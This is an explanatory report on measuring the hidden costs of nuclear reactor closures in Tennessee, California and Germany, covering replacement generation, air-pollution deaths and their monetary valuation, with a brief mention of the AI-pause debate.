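# Estimating the hidden costs of technology moratoria: nuclear phase-outs and the case for pausing AI

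## What is the hidden cost of a moratorium, and why look at nuclear power?

A moratorium is a halt to building, running or developing a technology, whether its backers call it temporary or permanent. Governments usually impose one to prevent a harm that people can picture, such as a reactor meltdown. People still want what the technology supplied, so they turn to a substitute, which may also do harm. That harm is the hidden cost of the moratorium. Much of it is what economists call an external cost, which falls on people other than the buyer and seller. For example, when a household buys electricity from a coal plant, people downwind breathe the smoke.

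The harm a halt prevents is far easier to see than the harm it causes. The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011 was a single event, and one estimate cited in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) puts its cost at 35 to 80 trillion yen ($330 to $750 billion) over forty years. In Germany, some 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in the days and weeks that followed. Deaths from the smoke of a replacement coal plant cannot be linked to named people. Researchers infer these premature deaths, meaning deaths earlier than expected, from statistics on whole populations. If the smoke causes a man with heart disease to die in March instead of the following winter, he gets an ordinary death certificate. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) pointed out that news coverage also focuses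 on radiation and misses other effects on public health.

The hidden costs of a moratorium do not necessarily outweigh its benefits. Closing reactors removes accident risk and stops the production of nuclear waste, and cost estimates leave out some of what supporters wanted. The German anti-nuclear movement also distrusted concentrated power and worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, according to an article in The Conversation published a year after the last closures.

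### The nuclear record

Nuclear power offers the best-measured cases of a moratorium's hidden costs. Electricity is expensive to store, so when a reactor stops, other plants must make up the loss at once, and meters record which plants do. Several reactors also shut abruptly, for reasons unrelated to fuel prices or demand. This gives researchers identification, meaning grounds for attributing a later change to the closure rather than to something else that changed at the same time.

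| Place | What stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley, US | Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants | Browns Ferry from March 1985, for about five years; Sequoyah from August 1985 to November 1988 |
| Many countries | Construction of new reactors slowed | After the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, April 1986; no fixed end |
| Japan | Existing reactors, after the Fukushima accident | From March 2011 |
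| California, US | San Onofre nuclear plant | January 2012; permanent retirement announced June 2013 |
| Germany | All reactors, in stages | Plan agreed 2000, lifetimes extended 2010, extension reversed 2011, last reactors closed April 2023 |

Some of these are moratoria only in a loose sense. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, stopped its reactors under pressure from safety inspectors, who had become much stricter after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. San Onofre's owner closed the plant after a steam generator leaked and months passed without permission to restart. Both cases are useful because a grid loses the same electricity whatever the reason for the closure.

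Germany's sequence is the most complicated. In June 2000 the government and the power companies agreed on a phase-out, a planned closure of existing plants over several years, with a cap on output equal to an average life of 32 years per reactor. A new government granted extensions of 8 or 14 years in September 2010. After the Fukushima accident six months later, Chancellor Angela Merkel declared a three-month moratorium and took the oldest reactors offline. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Nuclear Power in Germany* that a government safety commission then found all 17 reactors basically sound, but that the government decided on 30 May 2011 to close them all by 2022. The eight reactors already offline never restarted. The last three stayed open a few extra months because of the cut in Russian gas supplies.

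People who argue about an AI pause, a halt to training or deploying more capable AI systems, cite nuclear phase-outs because researchers have measured how they prevented one kind of harm and caused another. Opponents of a pause see the phase-outs as a warning about lost benefits, while supporters question whether a reactor accident is comparable to the disasters they fear from AI.

### Four steps from a closed reactor to a number of deaths

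Every estimate of a hidden cost needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the halt. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to construct it. For nuclear closures they go through four steps:

1. How much output did the halt remove?
2. What replaced that output?
3. What did the replacement do to air pollution or to prices?
4. How many deaths followed, and what money value should they carry?

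The first step is to estimate how much electricity the closed plant would have generated. San Onofre's past output is a fair guide, since the plant had a capacity of 2,150 megawatts and had generated about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, or roughly 85 percent of the maximum. For Germany, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity, a cautious figure because newer plants often reach 90 to 95 percent. They also had to decide how long the reactors would have kept running. The 2011 closures removed many years of output compared with the 2010 extension, but far fewer compared with the 2000 plan, under which a reactor that started in 1979 would have reached the average permitted age of 32 in 2011.

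In the second step, comparing the year before with the year after can be badly misleading, as Davis and Hausman (2015) show for California in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*. Between 2011 and 2012 the state's nuclear output fell by about 1.5 million megawatt-hours a month and its gas-fired output rose by about 2.6 million. The loss of San Onofre explains only part of the extra gas, because 2012 was also a dry year and hydroelectric output fell by 1.25 million megawatt-hours a month. To separate the two effects, Davis and Hausman estimated how much each generating unit tends to produce at each level of demand remaining after subtracting power from water, wind and other sources that burn no fuel. They used these estimates to work out which units would replace San Onofre's 2,150 megawatts.

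The same problem was harder in Germany, because coal became cheaper and gas more expensive in the years after 2011. Coal plants would have gained on gas plants even if every reactor had kept running. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly observations of power plants and border connections. They ran it twice, once with the closures and once without, using actual fuel prices and weather both times. The quality of such an estimate depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In their main version, they also kept the number of wind turbines and fossil-fuel plants the same in both runs, though Germany might have built fewer of either if it had kept its reactors.

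There are two ways to do the third step. Most studies trace pollution from the plants that ran more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi instead traced the effect of prices in Japan. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather.

The four steps are multiplied together, so doubling the assumed share of lost output that coal replaced, or the assumed danger of a given amount of smoke, roughly doubles the estimated death toll. This is one reason to expect ranges rather than single figures. For example, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the published version of the study, puts the cost of the German closures at €3 to €8 billion a year.

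### Which plant runs more

Grid operators generally switch on the plants with the lowest running costs first and add more expensive ones as demand rises, a process called dispatch. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012), nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants have the lowest running costs, and US nuclear plants almost always run at full capacity. Coal and gas plants are switched on later. The plant that raises its output when another closes or demand rises is called the marginal plant, and the harm from a closure depends largely on which plant that is.

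Suppose a small grid has three plants. The fuel costs per megawatt-hour below are the 2013 US averages that Davis and Hausman report. The plant sizes and demand are invented.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Fuel cost | Quiet hour (demand 1,400 MW): reactor open → closed | Busy hour (demand 1,800 MW): reactor open → closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1,000 | $8.20 | 1,000 → 0 | 1,000 → 0 |
| Coal | 1,500 | $25.20 | 400 → 1,400 | 800 → 1,500 |
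| Gas | 500 | $32.60 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 300 |

In the quiet hour, the coal plant was already running at part load, so it replaces the whole loss by burning more coal. The fuel bill rises by $17,000 (1,000 megawatt-hours at an extra $17 each), and the town next to the plant gets three and a half times as much smoke. In the busy hour, the coal plant reaches full output after adding 700 megawatts, so the gas plant has to start. Gas is much cleaner, so the health damage per lost megawatt-hour is smaller, but the price effect is larger. The most expensive plant running tends to set the wholesale price for all of them, so if fuel is the only running cost, the price of every megawatt-hour sold in that hour rises from $25.20 to $32.60.

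Real grids depart from this order because power lines fill up, some plants take hours to start, and air permits limit others. The order can also change. By 2012, cheap gas had begun to push efficient gas plants ahead of coal in parts of the United States. A reactor closure in a region with spare coal capacity can therefore do much more damage than the same closure where gas is next in the order. Tennessee in 1985 was a coal region, and Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line* describes how the Paradise coal plant in neighbouring Kentucky generated more power after the reactors stopped, and how babies born nearby were smaller.

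### From smoke to deaths

The pollutant that matters most in these estimates is PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Coal plants emit some directly, but most PM2.5 from coal forms in the air from sulphur dioxide. This pollution can drift a long way, so many of the people exposed to it live far from the plant.

Researchers measure the danger with cohort studies. They follow a large group of people for years, estimate the pollution where each person lives, and compare death rates between more and less exposed places after adjusting for differences such as age and income. The result is a relative risk. Jarvis and colleagues took theirs from ESCAPE, a project that pooled 22 European cohorts with more than 350,000 participants: the death rate is 1.07 times as high when annual PM2.5 is 5 micrograms per cubic metre higher. To turn this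 into deaths they used, in essence,

extra deaths = population × death rate × (1 − 1/e^(ρΔ)),

where Δ is the rise in PM2.5 and ρ is the risk per microgram, here ln(1.07)/5, or about 0.0135. The part in brackets is the share of deaths that would not have occurred without the added pollution. Take a city of one million people where 10,000 die each year. If a closure raises PM2.5 there by 1 microgram, the share is 1.34 percent, or about 134 deaths a year. No doctor could pick them out among the 10,000.

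The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the choice of study. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, covering 32.5 million deaths among Americans aged 65 and over from 1999 to 2016. They modelled how the wind carried pollution from each of 480 coal plants to each postal district. Each microgram of coal PM2.5 was associated with a relative risk of death of 1.0125, against 1.0060 for PM2.5 from all sources in the same population. Applied to the imaginary city, these ratios give about 123 and 60 deaths, though the comparison is rough because the ratios describe only older people. An estimate that treats coal PM2.5 like PM2.5 from other sources may therefore miss half the deaths.

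Henneman and colleagues attribute 460,000 Medicare deaths between 1999 and 2020 to coal PM2.5. The total drops to 200,000 or 240,000 with the lower risks that earlier studies used for PM2.5 in general, and rises to 790,000 when they correct their exposure model against measured sulphate. As in any cohort study, the result could be confounded, because people in smokier places may die sooner for some other reason. They calculated that a hidden factor would need a relative risk of about 1.125 with both coal pollution and mortality to explain the result away. That is not a very strong association, and they do not rule one out. A second test is more reassuring, because it found that the places where coal pollution fell most also had the largest falls in death rates.

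A closure typically exposes a great many people to slightly more pollution, so the estimates also depend on whether small doses kill. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, report that expert panels have consistently supported a straight-line relationship between PM2.5 and deaths with no safe threshold, though its exact shape is less certain below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. By contrast, Severnini found that birth weights in Tennessee fell where total airborne dust was above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and he detected no significant effect below that. His dust measure includes much coarser particles and his outcome is birth weight, so his finding is weak evidence about deaths from PM2.5.

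The date of a closure also matters. Coal plants have installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, and many have shut. Deaths attributable to coal among Medicare patients fell from an average of more than 43,000 a year in 1999–2007 to 1,600 in 2020. Applying a death rate per megawatt-hour from one decade or country to another therefore requires checking that the plants have similar pollution controls.

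### Putting a price on a death

To compare deaths with fuel bills, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would pay $10 each on average to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $1 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency stresses that this does not place a dollar value on any individual's life. Jarvis and colleagues used a VSL of $7.9 million for Germany. At that value, the 134 deaths in the imaginary city would count as a cost of about $1.06 billion a year.

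Economists infer such figures from surveys or from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The EPA's own number rests on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) argue that the agency should update this evidence. A more basic difficulty is that air pollution kills mainly older people, and a single VSL counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 40. Some analysts prefer to count life-years (years of life lost or gained), which lowers the estimated cost of the same pollution.

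The EPA recently went further and stopped pricing these deaths. Its gas turbine rule, released on 12 January 2026, dropped money values for the health benefits of cutting PM2.5 and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency argued that its old figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", as quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), and promised to resume pricing the benefits once its models are good enough. A spokesperson said the agency still considers health effects. Hubbell, who once led the EPA team that built its benefits software, and Krupnick reply that the agency has published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that the same rule gives industry's costs in dollars with only six lines on how uncertain those are. They have a professional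 stake in the method, but their point about unequal treatment is a good one. Under this kind of accounting, an analysis of closing a reactor and burning more coal would include the higher fuel bill but put no price on the deaths.

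## What replaces a reactor when it closes?

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had eleven large coal plants that could make up for the reactors it had shut down. California in 2012 had almost no coal power but plenty of gas plants. The two grids lost similar amounts of electricity, about 1.8 million megawatt-hours a month in the Tennessee Valley and 1.5 million in California, so comparing them shows how much the cost of a closure depends on what replaces the reactors.

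### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

In a 2015 working paper that led to a 2017 article in *Nature Energy*, Severnini compared each TVA plant's output in the eighteen months before the shutdown with its output in the eighteen months after, adjusting for temperature, rainfall and season. A new coal plant typically takes two years to build, so the replacement power had to come from existing plants.

His estimates are consistent with coal replacing nuclear power one for one. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the lost electricity and nearly doubled its output. The Cumberland plant raised its output by about half. Five other coal plants supplied the rest, and four barely changed their output. Most of this pattern is explained by TVA relying more on plants that were cheaper to run, especially those with cheaper coal. The running costs did not include the harm from smoke to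 people living nearby.

A drought complicates the result. In 1985, one of the valley's driest years on record, TVA's dams produced about 5 million megawatt-hours less than usual, equal to nearly a quarter of the lost nuclear output. If Severnini's adjustment for rainfall is imperfect, the drought caused some of the extra coal burning.

Airborne dust near TVA's plants had been declining before the shutdown, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It then rose from the 40s to the 50s (in micrograms per cubic metre) in the county around Paradise, and from the 30s to the 40s around Cumberland. Both counties stayed below the legal limit of 75. The increase around Paradise was 27 percent, according to a report on climatechange.ie.

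To see whether this harmed babies, Severnini used a method called difference-in-differences. He took the change in birth weight near plants that ran harder and subtracted the change near coal plants whose output hardly moved, to account for other things that may have changed for mothers in those years. Near Paradise, babies born after the shutdown were 134 grams lighter than this comparison would predict, about 4 percent of the earlier average of 3,267 grams. Severnini reports 5.4 percent, which comes from a separate regression that measures proportional changes. Shorter pregnancies account for about a third of the lost weight.

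He also ran an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each period before and after a dated event. Before the shutdown, birth weights near Paradise followed the same trend as those in the comparison counties. Babies born in the first three months afterwards, who had little exposure in the womb, were no lighter. Those born in the next three months were 97 grams lighter, and those born in the three months after that were 146 grams lighter. This timing is good evidence that pollution was responsible, since an unrelated change in the county would have had to follow the same schedule to explain the pattern.

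The size of the effect is much less certain than the switch to coal. The estimate rests on one county, and Severnini found no loss of birth weight around Cumberland, where dust rose by a similar amount. He suggests that dust became harmful only above a threshold, but something specific to the Paradise area could also explain the difference. The effect is also at least twice as large as the average in a 2012 review of other studies. But his method could miss some harm. Fine particles travel far, so babies in the comparison counties may have breathed some of the extra smoke too, and the subtraction would remove any effect they shared.

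Severnini measured birth weight, not deaths. Some evidence on deaths comes from the reverse case, coal plant closures. According to *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, US coal plant retirements cut PM2.5 by about 2.1 micrograms per cubic metre and mortality by 3.6 percent. That is about 1.7 percent per microgram, somewhat more than the 1.34 percent that the European cohort studies imply.

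### Gas in California

The power that replaced San Onofre's is harder to trace because more than a hundred plants could have contributed. Davis and Hausman estimated how much each of 184 generating units tended to produce at different levels of the demand left for gas plants, which they divided into steps of 1,075 megawatt-hours. Losing San Onofre's 2,150 megawatts raised that demand by two steps, so they could predict each unit's response from what it used to produce at the higher level.

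Suppose a gas unit produced 40 megawatt-hours on average at one step and 160 two steps higher. If closing San Onofre moves an hour from the lower step to the higher one, the unit should produce an extra 120 megawatt-hours in that hour. Davis and Hausman added up these predictions for all units and compared them with the units' actual output in the year after the closure.

Gas plants inside California replaced most of the power lost when San Onofre closed. Imports may have covered about a quarter of it on average, but less than 1 percent in the busiest hours. The extra generation cost almost $68,000 an hour. The closure saved about $28,000 an hour in San Onofre's running costs, so the net cost over twelve months was about $350 million. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tons. At $35 a ton, the value the US government then used for climate damage, that adds about $316 million.

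These figures assume that San Onofre would have run at full capacity all year. At its long-run average of about 85 percent, they would be roughly 15 percent lower. But the carbon estimate is too low if some of the imported power came from coal.

The harm differed from that in Tennessee. Gas plants emit so little sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide that Davis and Hausman judged the damage from these pollutants small compared with that from carbon dioxide. The replacement power emitted a little under half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Coal power typically emits about twice as much carbon dioxide and far more of the pollutants that form PM2.5.

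However, Californians paid more for their electricity. *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown*, a separate regression study, found that the closure raised wholesale prices by $6 to $9 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average price of $32 in the year after the closure. Most of that increase was a transfer from buyers to the owners of other power plants, so it should not be added to the $350 million. In the Tennessee Valley, household rates stayed stable in 1985 and bills rose by about 6 percent the next year. Coal power kept the shutdown cheap for customers but harmed people who lived near the coal plants.

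The cost of closing a reactor also depends on the price of what replaces it. Gas had become much cheaper since 2007, and Davis and Hausman calculate that at 2007 prices the added generating cost would have been twice as high. The actual cost of $350 million was close to the $340 million a year that San Onofre's owners would have spent on staff, security and other fixed costs to keep it open, so the closure probably made financial sense. Counting carbon emissions makes that less clear, but Davis and Hausman did not put a price on accident risk or waste storage, both of which the closure reduced.

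### The wires between the plants

A grid may have cheap spare plants but be unable to use them. The San Onofre nuclear plant stood between Los Angeles and San Diego, where demand is very high and few lines bring in power from elsewhere. Before 2012, wholesale prices in northern and southern California were the same in most hours. After the plant closed, they often diverged because the lines from the north were full.

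Davis and Hausman measured the effect by comparing each region's predicted response with its actual response. The table shows extra output in megawatt-hours per hour.

| Region | All hours: predicted → actual | Busiest 5 percent of hours: predicted → actual |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 892 → 1,042 | 1,207 → 1,638 |
| Central California | 300 → 320 | 174 → 178 |
| Northern California | 944 → 804 | 753 → 372 |

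In the busiest hours, southern plants supplied about three-quarters of the replacement power, although cheaper plants stood idle in the north. The southern plants also had to replace San Onofre's support for local voltage, because voltage drops over long distances. These limits on where replacement power could come from account for about $40 million of the $350 million.

The gaps between prediction and behaviour had another cause. Two southern plants, Alamitos and Redondo, ran far less than predicted in the busiest hours, when they should have run more. Federal regulators had accused the bank JPMorgan of manipulating the market through these and other plants between 2010 and 2012, and it agreed to pay $410 million. The fact that the method picked out these two plants suggests that it detects real behaviour, but also that some of the measured change may have had nothing to do with San Onofre.

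### Why the reason for a closure matters

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the closure. This is most believable when the closure is sudden and its cause has no other effect on the power market. A leaking steam generator met both conditions well, because it did not change the price of gas or the demand for electricity, and competitors had no time to prepare.

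A reactor closed for economic reasons is a poor test of how closures affect air pollution, because the conditions that led to the closure can also change how much coal plants run. If cheap gas makes a reactor uncompetitive, it also pushes coal plants out of the market, so smoke may fall in the year after the reactor closes. A researcher who credited the whole change to the closure would wrongly conclude that shutting a reactor cleans the air. A weak economy would mislead in a similar way, since it makes reactors unprofitable and also reduces coal plants' output. The study of coal-plant retirements has the same weakness, because owners also choose when to retire a coal plant.

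Advance notice creates a second problem. If everyone knows that a reactor will close in three years, other companies can build plants or power lines before then, so the "before" period already includes part of the response. Andrew Cuomo, for example, had sought the closure of New York's Indian Point plant for years while he was governor because it stood 25 miles from New York City. French (2025), in *Cuomo's Indian Point shutdown haunts NYC's electric mix*, reports that gas plants replaced the lost output and that the state's electricity emissions rose by 22 percent. Carbon Tax Center's *5 years on, the Indian Point disaster is its shutdown* (2025) simply subtracts 2019 output from output five years later, and finds that New York's annual nuclear output fell by 17.7 million megawatt-hours while its fossil-fuel output rose by 15.4 million.

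The two figures are close enough to make replacement by gas very likely. They are weaker evidence than the San Onofre figures, because the five years included a pandemic and the subtraction counts every other change in that period as an effect of the closure. The Carbon Tax Center is also an advocacy group.

Even a sudden shutdown does not remove the problem entirely, since droughts struck both places at the same time. Davis and Hausman also had to assume that California's gas plants would have kept the same ranking by running cost in 2012, which is reasonable when nearly all the plants burn the same fuel. They warn that their method would work less well where changing fuel prices alter the ranking of coal and gas plants. This happened in Germany, where Jarvis and colleagues used machine learning instead.

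Researchers can test such assumptions by repeating the analysis with a false closure date. If the method finds an "effect" when nothing closed, it is measuring something else. Severnini moved the shutdown to March 1979 and found no consistent effect on dust or birth weight. Davis and Hausman repeated their analysis for six other years and never found a transmission cost as high as $40 million. Some years came close, so they advise caution about that figure. Their estimate of the fuel cost is much firmer because it draws on thousands of hours with different levels of demand.

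### Closing every reactor in a model

Natural experiments cover only closures that have happened, and the United States has never closed all its reactors. Lyssa Freese, then a graduate student at MIT, and her colleagues simulated a full shutdown. They entered each power plant's costs and emissions over a year into a computer model of the grid, removed the reactors, and used the model to calculate which plants would run instead. A second model simulated how the pollution would spread and react in the air to form ozone and fine particles.

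S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) summarises estimates of what would happen if all US reactors closed. Coal, gas and oil would replace them, and the added air pollution would cause 5,200 more deaths in a year. With the renewable capacity that planners expected by 2030, the number would fall to 260, about a twentieth as many. Climate change from the added carbon dioxide would kill a further 80,000 to 160,000 people over a century. Black Americans, who disproportionately live near fossil-fuel plants, would be the most exposed to the extra pollution.

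A simulation can compare substitutes, follow smoke across the whole country and estimate who breathes it, none of which Severnini's comparison of a few counties could do. The researchers accept that the reactors will not all close at once, and present their results as a way to find the regions most at risk. Such models are also useful before a decision, though campaigners can use them too. For example, Business Wire's *New Report Warns of Dire Health Consequences if Nuclear Power Plants Close* carried an estimate, promoted by the advocacy group Nuclear Matters, that closing three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania would cause 126 extra deaths a year.

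The weakness of a simulation is that its results depend on modeling choices. An earlier version of the Freese study, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, put the toll at 9,200 deaths a year, against 5,200 in the published article. In that earlier version, closing the coal plants along with the reactors caused more simulated harm from fine particles than closing the reactors alone, because the grid fell back on oil and gas plants with high emissions. Gas is a clean substitute in California partly because the state's gas plants have low emissions.

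Davis and Hausman considered using a simulation for San Onofre but rejected it. They argue that engineering models of the grid assume power companies have more information than they do, and simplify conditions that change daily. Their data recorded what companies did, including the behaviour at Alamitos and Redondo that no cost-minimising model would have predicted. However, their main results cover only one year, and grids adapt. When they extended the period to June 2013, the gap between northern and southern plants had already begun to narrow, as one would expect once new transmission lines relieve the congestion.

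## What did Germany's reactor closures cost?

Germany's reactor closures cost €3 to €8 billion a year, according to a June 2022 article by Jarvis and colleagues. Most of the cost comes from premature deaths caused by air pollution. Coal plants replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and Germany also exported less electricity than it otherwise would have.

Their 2019 working paper put the cost higher, at $12.2 billion a year, or about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The published article extends the data from 2017 to 2019. As co-author Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022), its results also allow for faster investment in wind and solar power after the closures. A similar allowance in the working paper lowered the total only to $10.4 billion, still above the top of the published range (about $9 billion). The extra years and other revised assumptions must account for the rest of the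 difference. The most important changes were probably to the assumptions about how many deaths air pollution causes and what monetary value to put on them, because these affect the total most in the working paper's breakdown.

### A sudden shutdown in a changing market

Like San Onofre's closure, the German shutdown works as a natural experiment because it was sudden and its cause lay outside the power market. On 15 March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident began, the government took eight reactors offline. They made up 8.4 gigawatts, or close to 5 percent, of the country's generating capacity. Power companies had little reason to expect this so soon after the 2010 extension.

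*Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) describes Germany's reversal on nuclear power as a rare case of a government turning its policy around in less than a year. It draws on a 2013 study by Haunss, Dietz and Nullmeier, who found that supporters of longer reactor lifetimes never developed a coherent set of demands in the public debate. The German economics ministry (BMWK, 2021) also gives a political cause, a "broad consensus".

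Jarvis and colleagues first made use of the suddenness of the shutdown, much as Davis and Hausman had done for California. They compared hours from the year before and the year after in which demand minus renewable output was the same. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in a typical hour. Hard coal plants added 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours, and gas plants added about 2, rising to 6 when demand was very high. Plants burning lignite, a cheap and very dirty soft brown coal, added about 1, and only when demand was low.

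This comparison is believable over a single year, but it cannot measure a policy that lasted much longer. Two more reactors closed in 2015 and 2017, and power companies had time to prepare because the government had announced those closures in advance. The comparison also covers only whole fuel types, since hourly records for individual German plants begin in 2015. This makes deaths harder to count, because two coal plants with the same output can differ greatly in how much they pollute and how many people live nearby.

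Over several years, other changes swamp the effect of the closures. The table gives output in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million megawatt-hours.

| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output | 134.7 | 70.5 |
| Hard coal output | 93.9 | 83.5 |
| Lignite output | 130.9 | 137.9 |
| Gas output | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| Wind, solar and hydroelectric output | 60.6 | 157.1 |
| Net exports | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| Wholesale price ($ per megawatt-hour) | 70.68 | 41.81 |

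As its nuclear output halved, Germany burned less hard coal, exported almost ten times as much electricity and paid 41 percent less for it. These changes can't simply be attributed to the closures, because renewable output also rose by 96 TWh, 1.5 times the fall in nuclear output, and coal became much cheaper. Measuring the closures' effect requires estimating how much further coal burning would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open.

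### Predicting each plant's output twice

Jarvis and colleagues ran their machine-learning model with and without the closures. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. A decision tree splits past observations using yes-or-no questions, such as whether demand was above 40,000 megawatts or whether a plant was cheaper to run than the marginal plant, until each group contains similar cases. Its prediction for a new case is the average of the group in which that case lands. The researchers don't have to specify in advance how demand, costs and plant type combine, which helps because a plant's output depends on all of them at once.

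They trained the random forest on the hourly output of large plants from 2015 to 2017. They had data on demand, weather and running costs back to 2010, so they could predict each plant's output from 2010 to 2017, including the years with no plant records. They treated each cross-border power line as another plant, with negative output when Germany was exporting.

The closures enter the calculation only through demand. Suppose that on an evening in late 2017, after subtracting renewable and nuclear output, 45,000 megawatts of demand remain for coal, gas, oil and imports. The closed reactors would have had a capacity of about 11,000 megawatts by then, and at the assumed 80 percent they would have supplied 8,800. Without the closures, the other plants would have to meet only 36,200 megawatts. The forest predicts each plant's output at both levels of demand by drawing on hours with similar conditions,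 and the difference is the estimated effect of the closures on that plant in that hour. Jarvis and colleagues also adjusted the reactors' assumed output by month, because reactors usually stop for maintenance in summer.

The two runs did not balance at first, because the forest's middle predictions implied about 40 TWh a year of replacement power, while the lost nuclear output was about 50 TWh. Jarvis and colleagues closed the gap by using slightly higher predictions from within the forest's plausible range for each plant. Some correction was unavoidable because supply has to equal demand, but it means that they imposed the total amount of replacement power and the forest determined only each plant's share.

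They tested the forest by training it on four-fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. R-squared, the share of the variation in output that the predictions capture, was 0.61 for hourly output and 0.93 for annual averages. An ordinary linear regression with the same inputs scored 0.37 and 0.63. The annual score matters more here because errors in single hours largely cancel out over a year.

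The test was easier than the real task, though. Jarvis and colleagues chose the fifths at random from the same three years, so the hours they held back were next to hours they had used to train the forest. The test is weaker evidence for 2011 to 2014, when coal and gas had different relative prices. For those years they had only an indirect check. Pollution monitors near a plant should record more pollution on days when the forest predicts higher output. For most pollutants they did, and the link was about as strong as the link with recorded output. Sulphur dioxide showed no link to either predicted or recorded output.

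The forest's predictions of total output also do not match the recorded totals very well. With the closures included, it predicted average gas output of 39.8 TWh a year and oil output of 11.1 TWh. Recorded gas output was 53.6 TWh in 2010 and 72.3 TWh in 2017, and recorded oil output was below 4 TWh in both years. Output in the years between could have been different, and errors common to the runs with and without the closures cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But the training data covered only about half of Germany's gas capacity, and if the forest underestimates how readily gas plants run, it probably gives coal too large a share of the replacement.

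A random forest also gives no ordinary standard errors, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance. Jarvis and colleagues explain that statisticians cannot derive them for such predictions unless closures are assigned at random. The team could therefore show uncertainty only by changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation.

### What ran instead

The working paper's estimates are annual averages from March 2011 to the end of 2017, in TWh.

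| | With closures | Without closures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.3 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power, and hard coal and lignite together replaced about 65 percent. Lignite was the cheapest fossil fuel to burn, so most lignite plants were already running near capacity, while hard coal plants had more to spare. Coal replaced nuclear power in Tennessee for the same reason, though gas and foreign trade replaced a larger share of the lost power in Germany.

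The closures raised Germany's net imports by 10.2 TWh, but Germany remained a net exporter throughout. It sold its neighbours less than it would have otherwise, and most of the change was in trade with Denmark, France and the Czech Republic. Power plants abroad therefore ran more. Jarvis and colleagues counted pollution only inside Germany, so their estimate leaves out any deaths this extra generation caused abroad.

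Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent, and hard coal plants accounted for 25.8 million tonnes of the increase. Forecasts from energy models tended to be lower. *Nuclear phase-out* summarises work by Knopf and colleagues, who calculated that ending nuclear power in 2015 instead of 2020 or 2022 would add 64 million tonnes in total, or roughly 9 to 13 million for each year earlier. The two estimates need not agree, because they cover different closures. The Knopf model also minimised the cost of meeting demand over time, which allows a smoother adjustment than real companies are likely to manage.

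### From deaths to dollars

Jarvis and colleagues then priced the differences between the two runs, in 2017 dollars.

| | Change in cost ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Running costs of power plants, including trade | +1.6 |
| Climate damage from carbon dioxide | +1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | +8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | +0.2 |
| Nuclear accident risk and waste | −0.2 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +12.2 |

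The climate cost is 36.3 million tonnes multiplied by $50 a tonne. The cost of deaths is based on 1,142 extra deaths a year, about 905 of them caused by hard coal plants. At $7.9 million each, these deaths would cost $9.0 billion. The working paper reports $8.7 billion, which implies about $7.6 million per death, and does not explain the difference.

The last saving in the table is the benefit the closures were meant to bring. They lowered accident risk and, according to BMWK, avoided radioactive waste that would have filled about 500 storage casks. Accident risk is much harder to price than the table suggests, but this difficulty does not change the estimate of how the closures affected coal burning.

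Deaths make up over 70 percent of the total, so the value of a statistical life matters a great deal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put the German VSL at about $3 million, among the lowest figures that Jarvis and colleagues found. Using it, the cost of the deaths falls in proportion:

$8.7 billion × (3 ÷ 7.9) = $3.3 billion.

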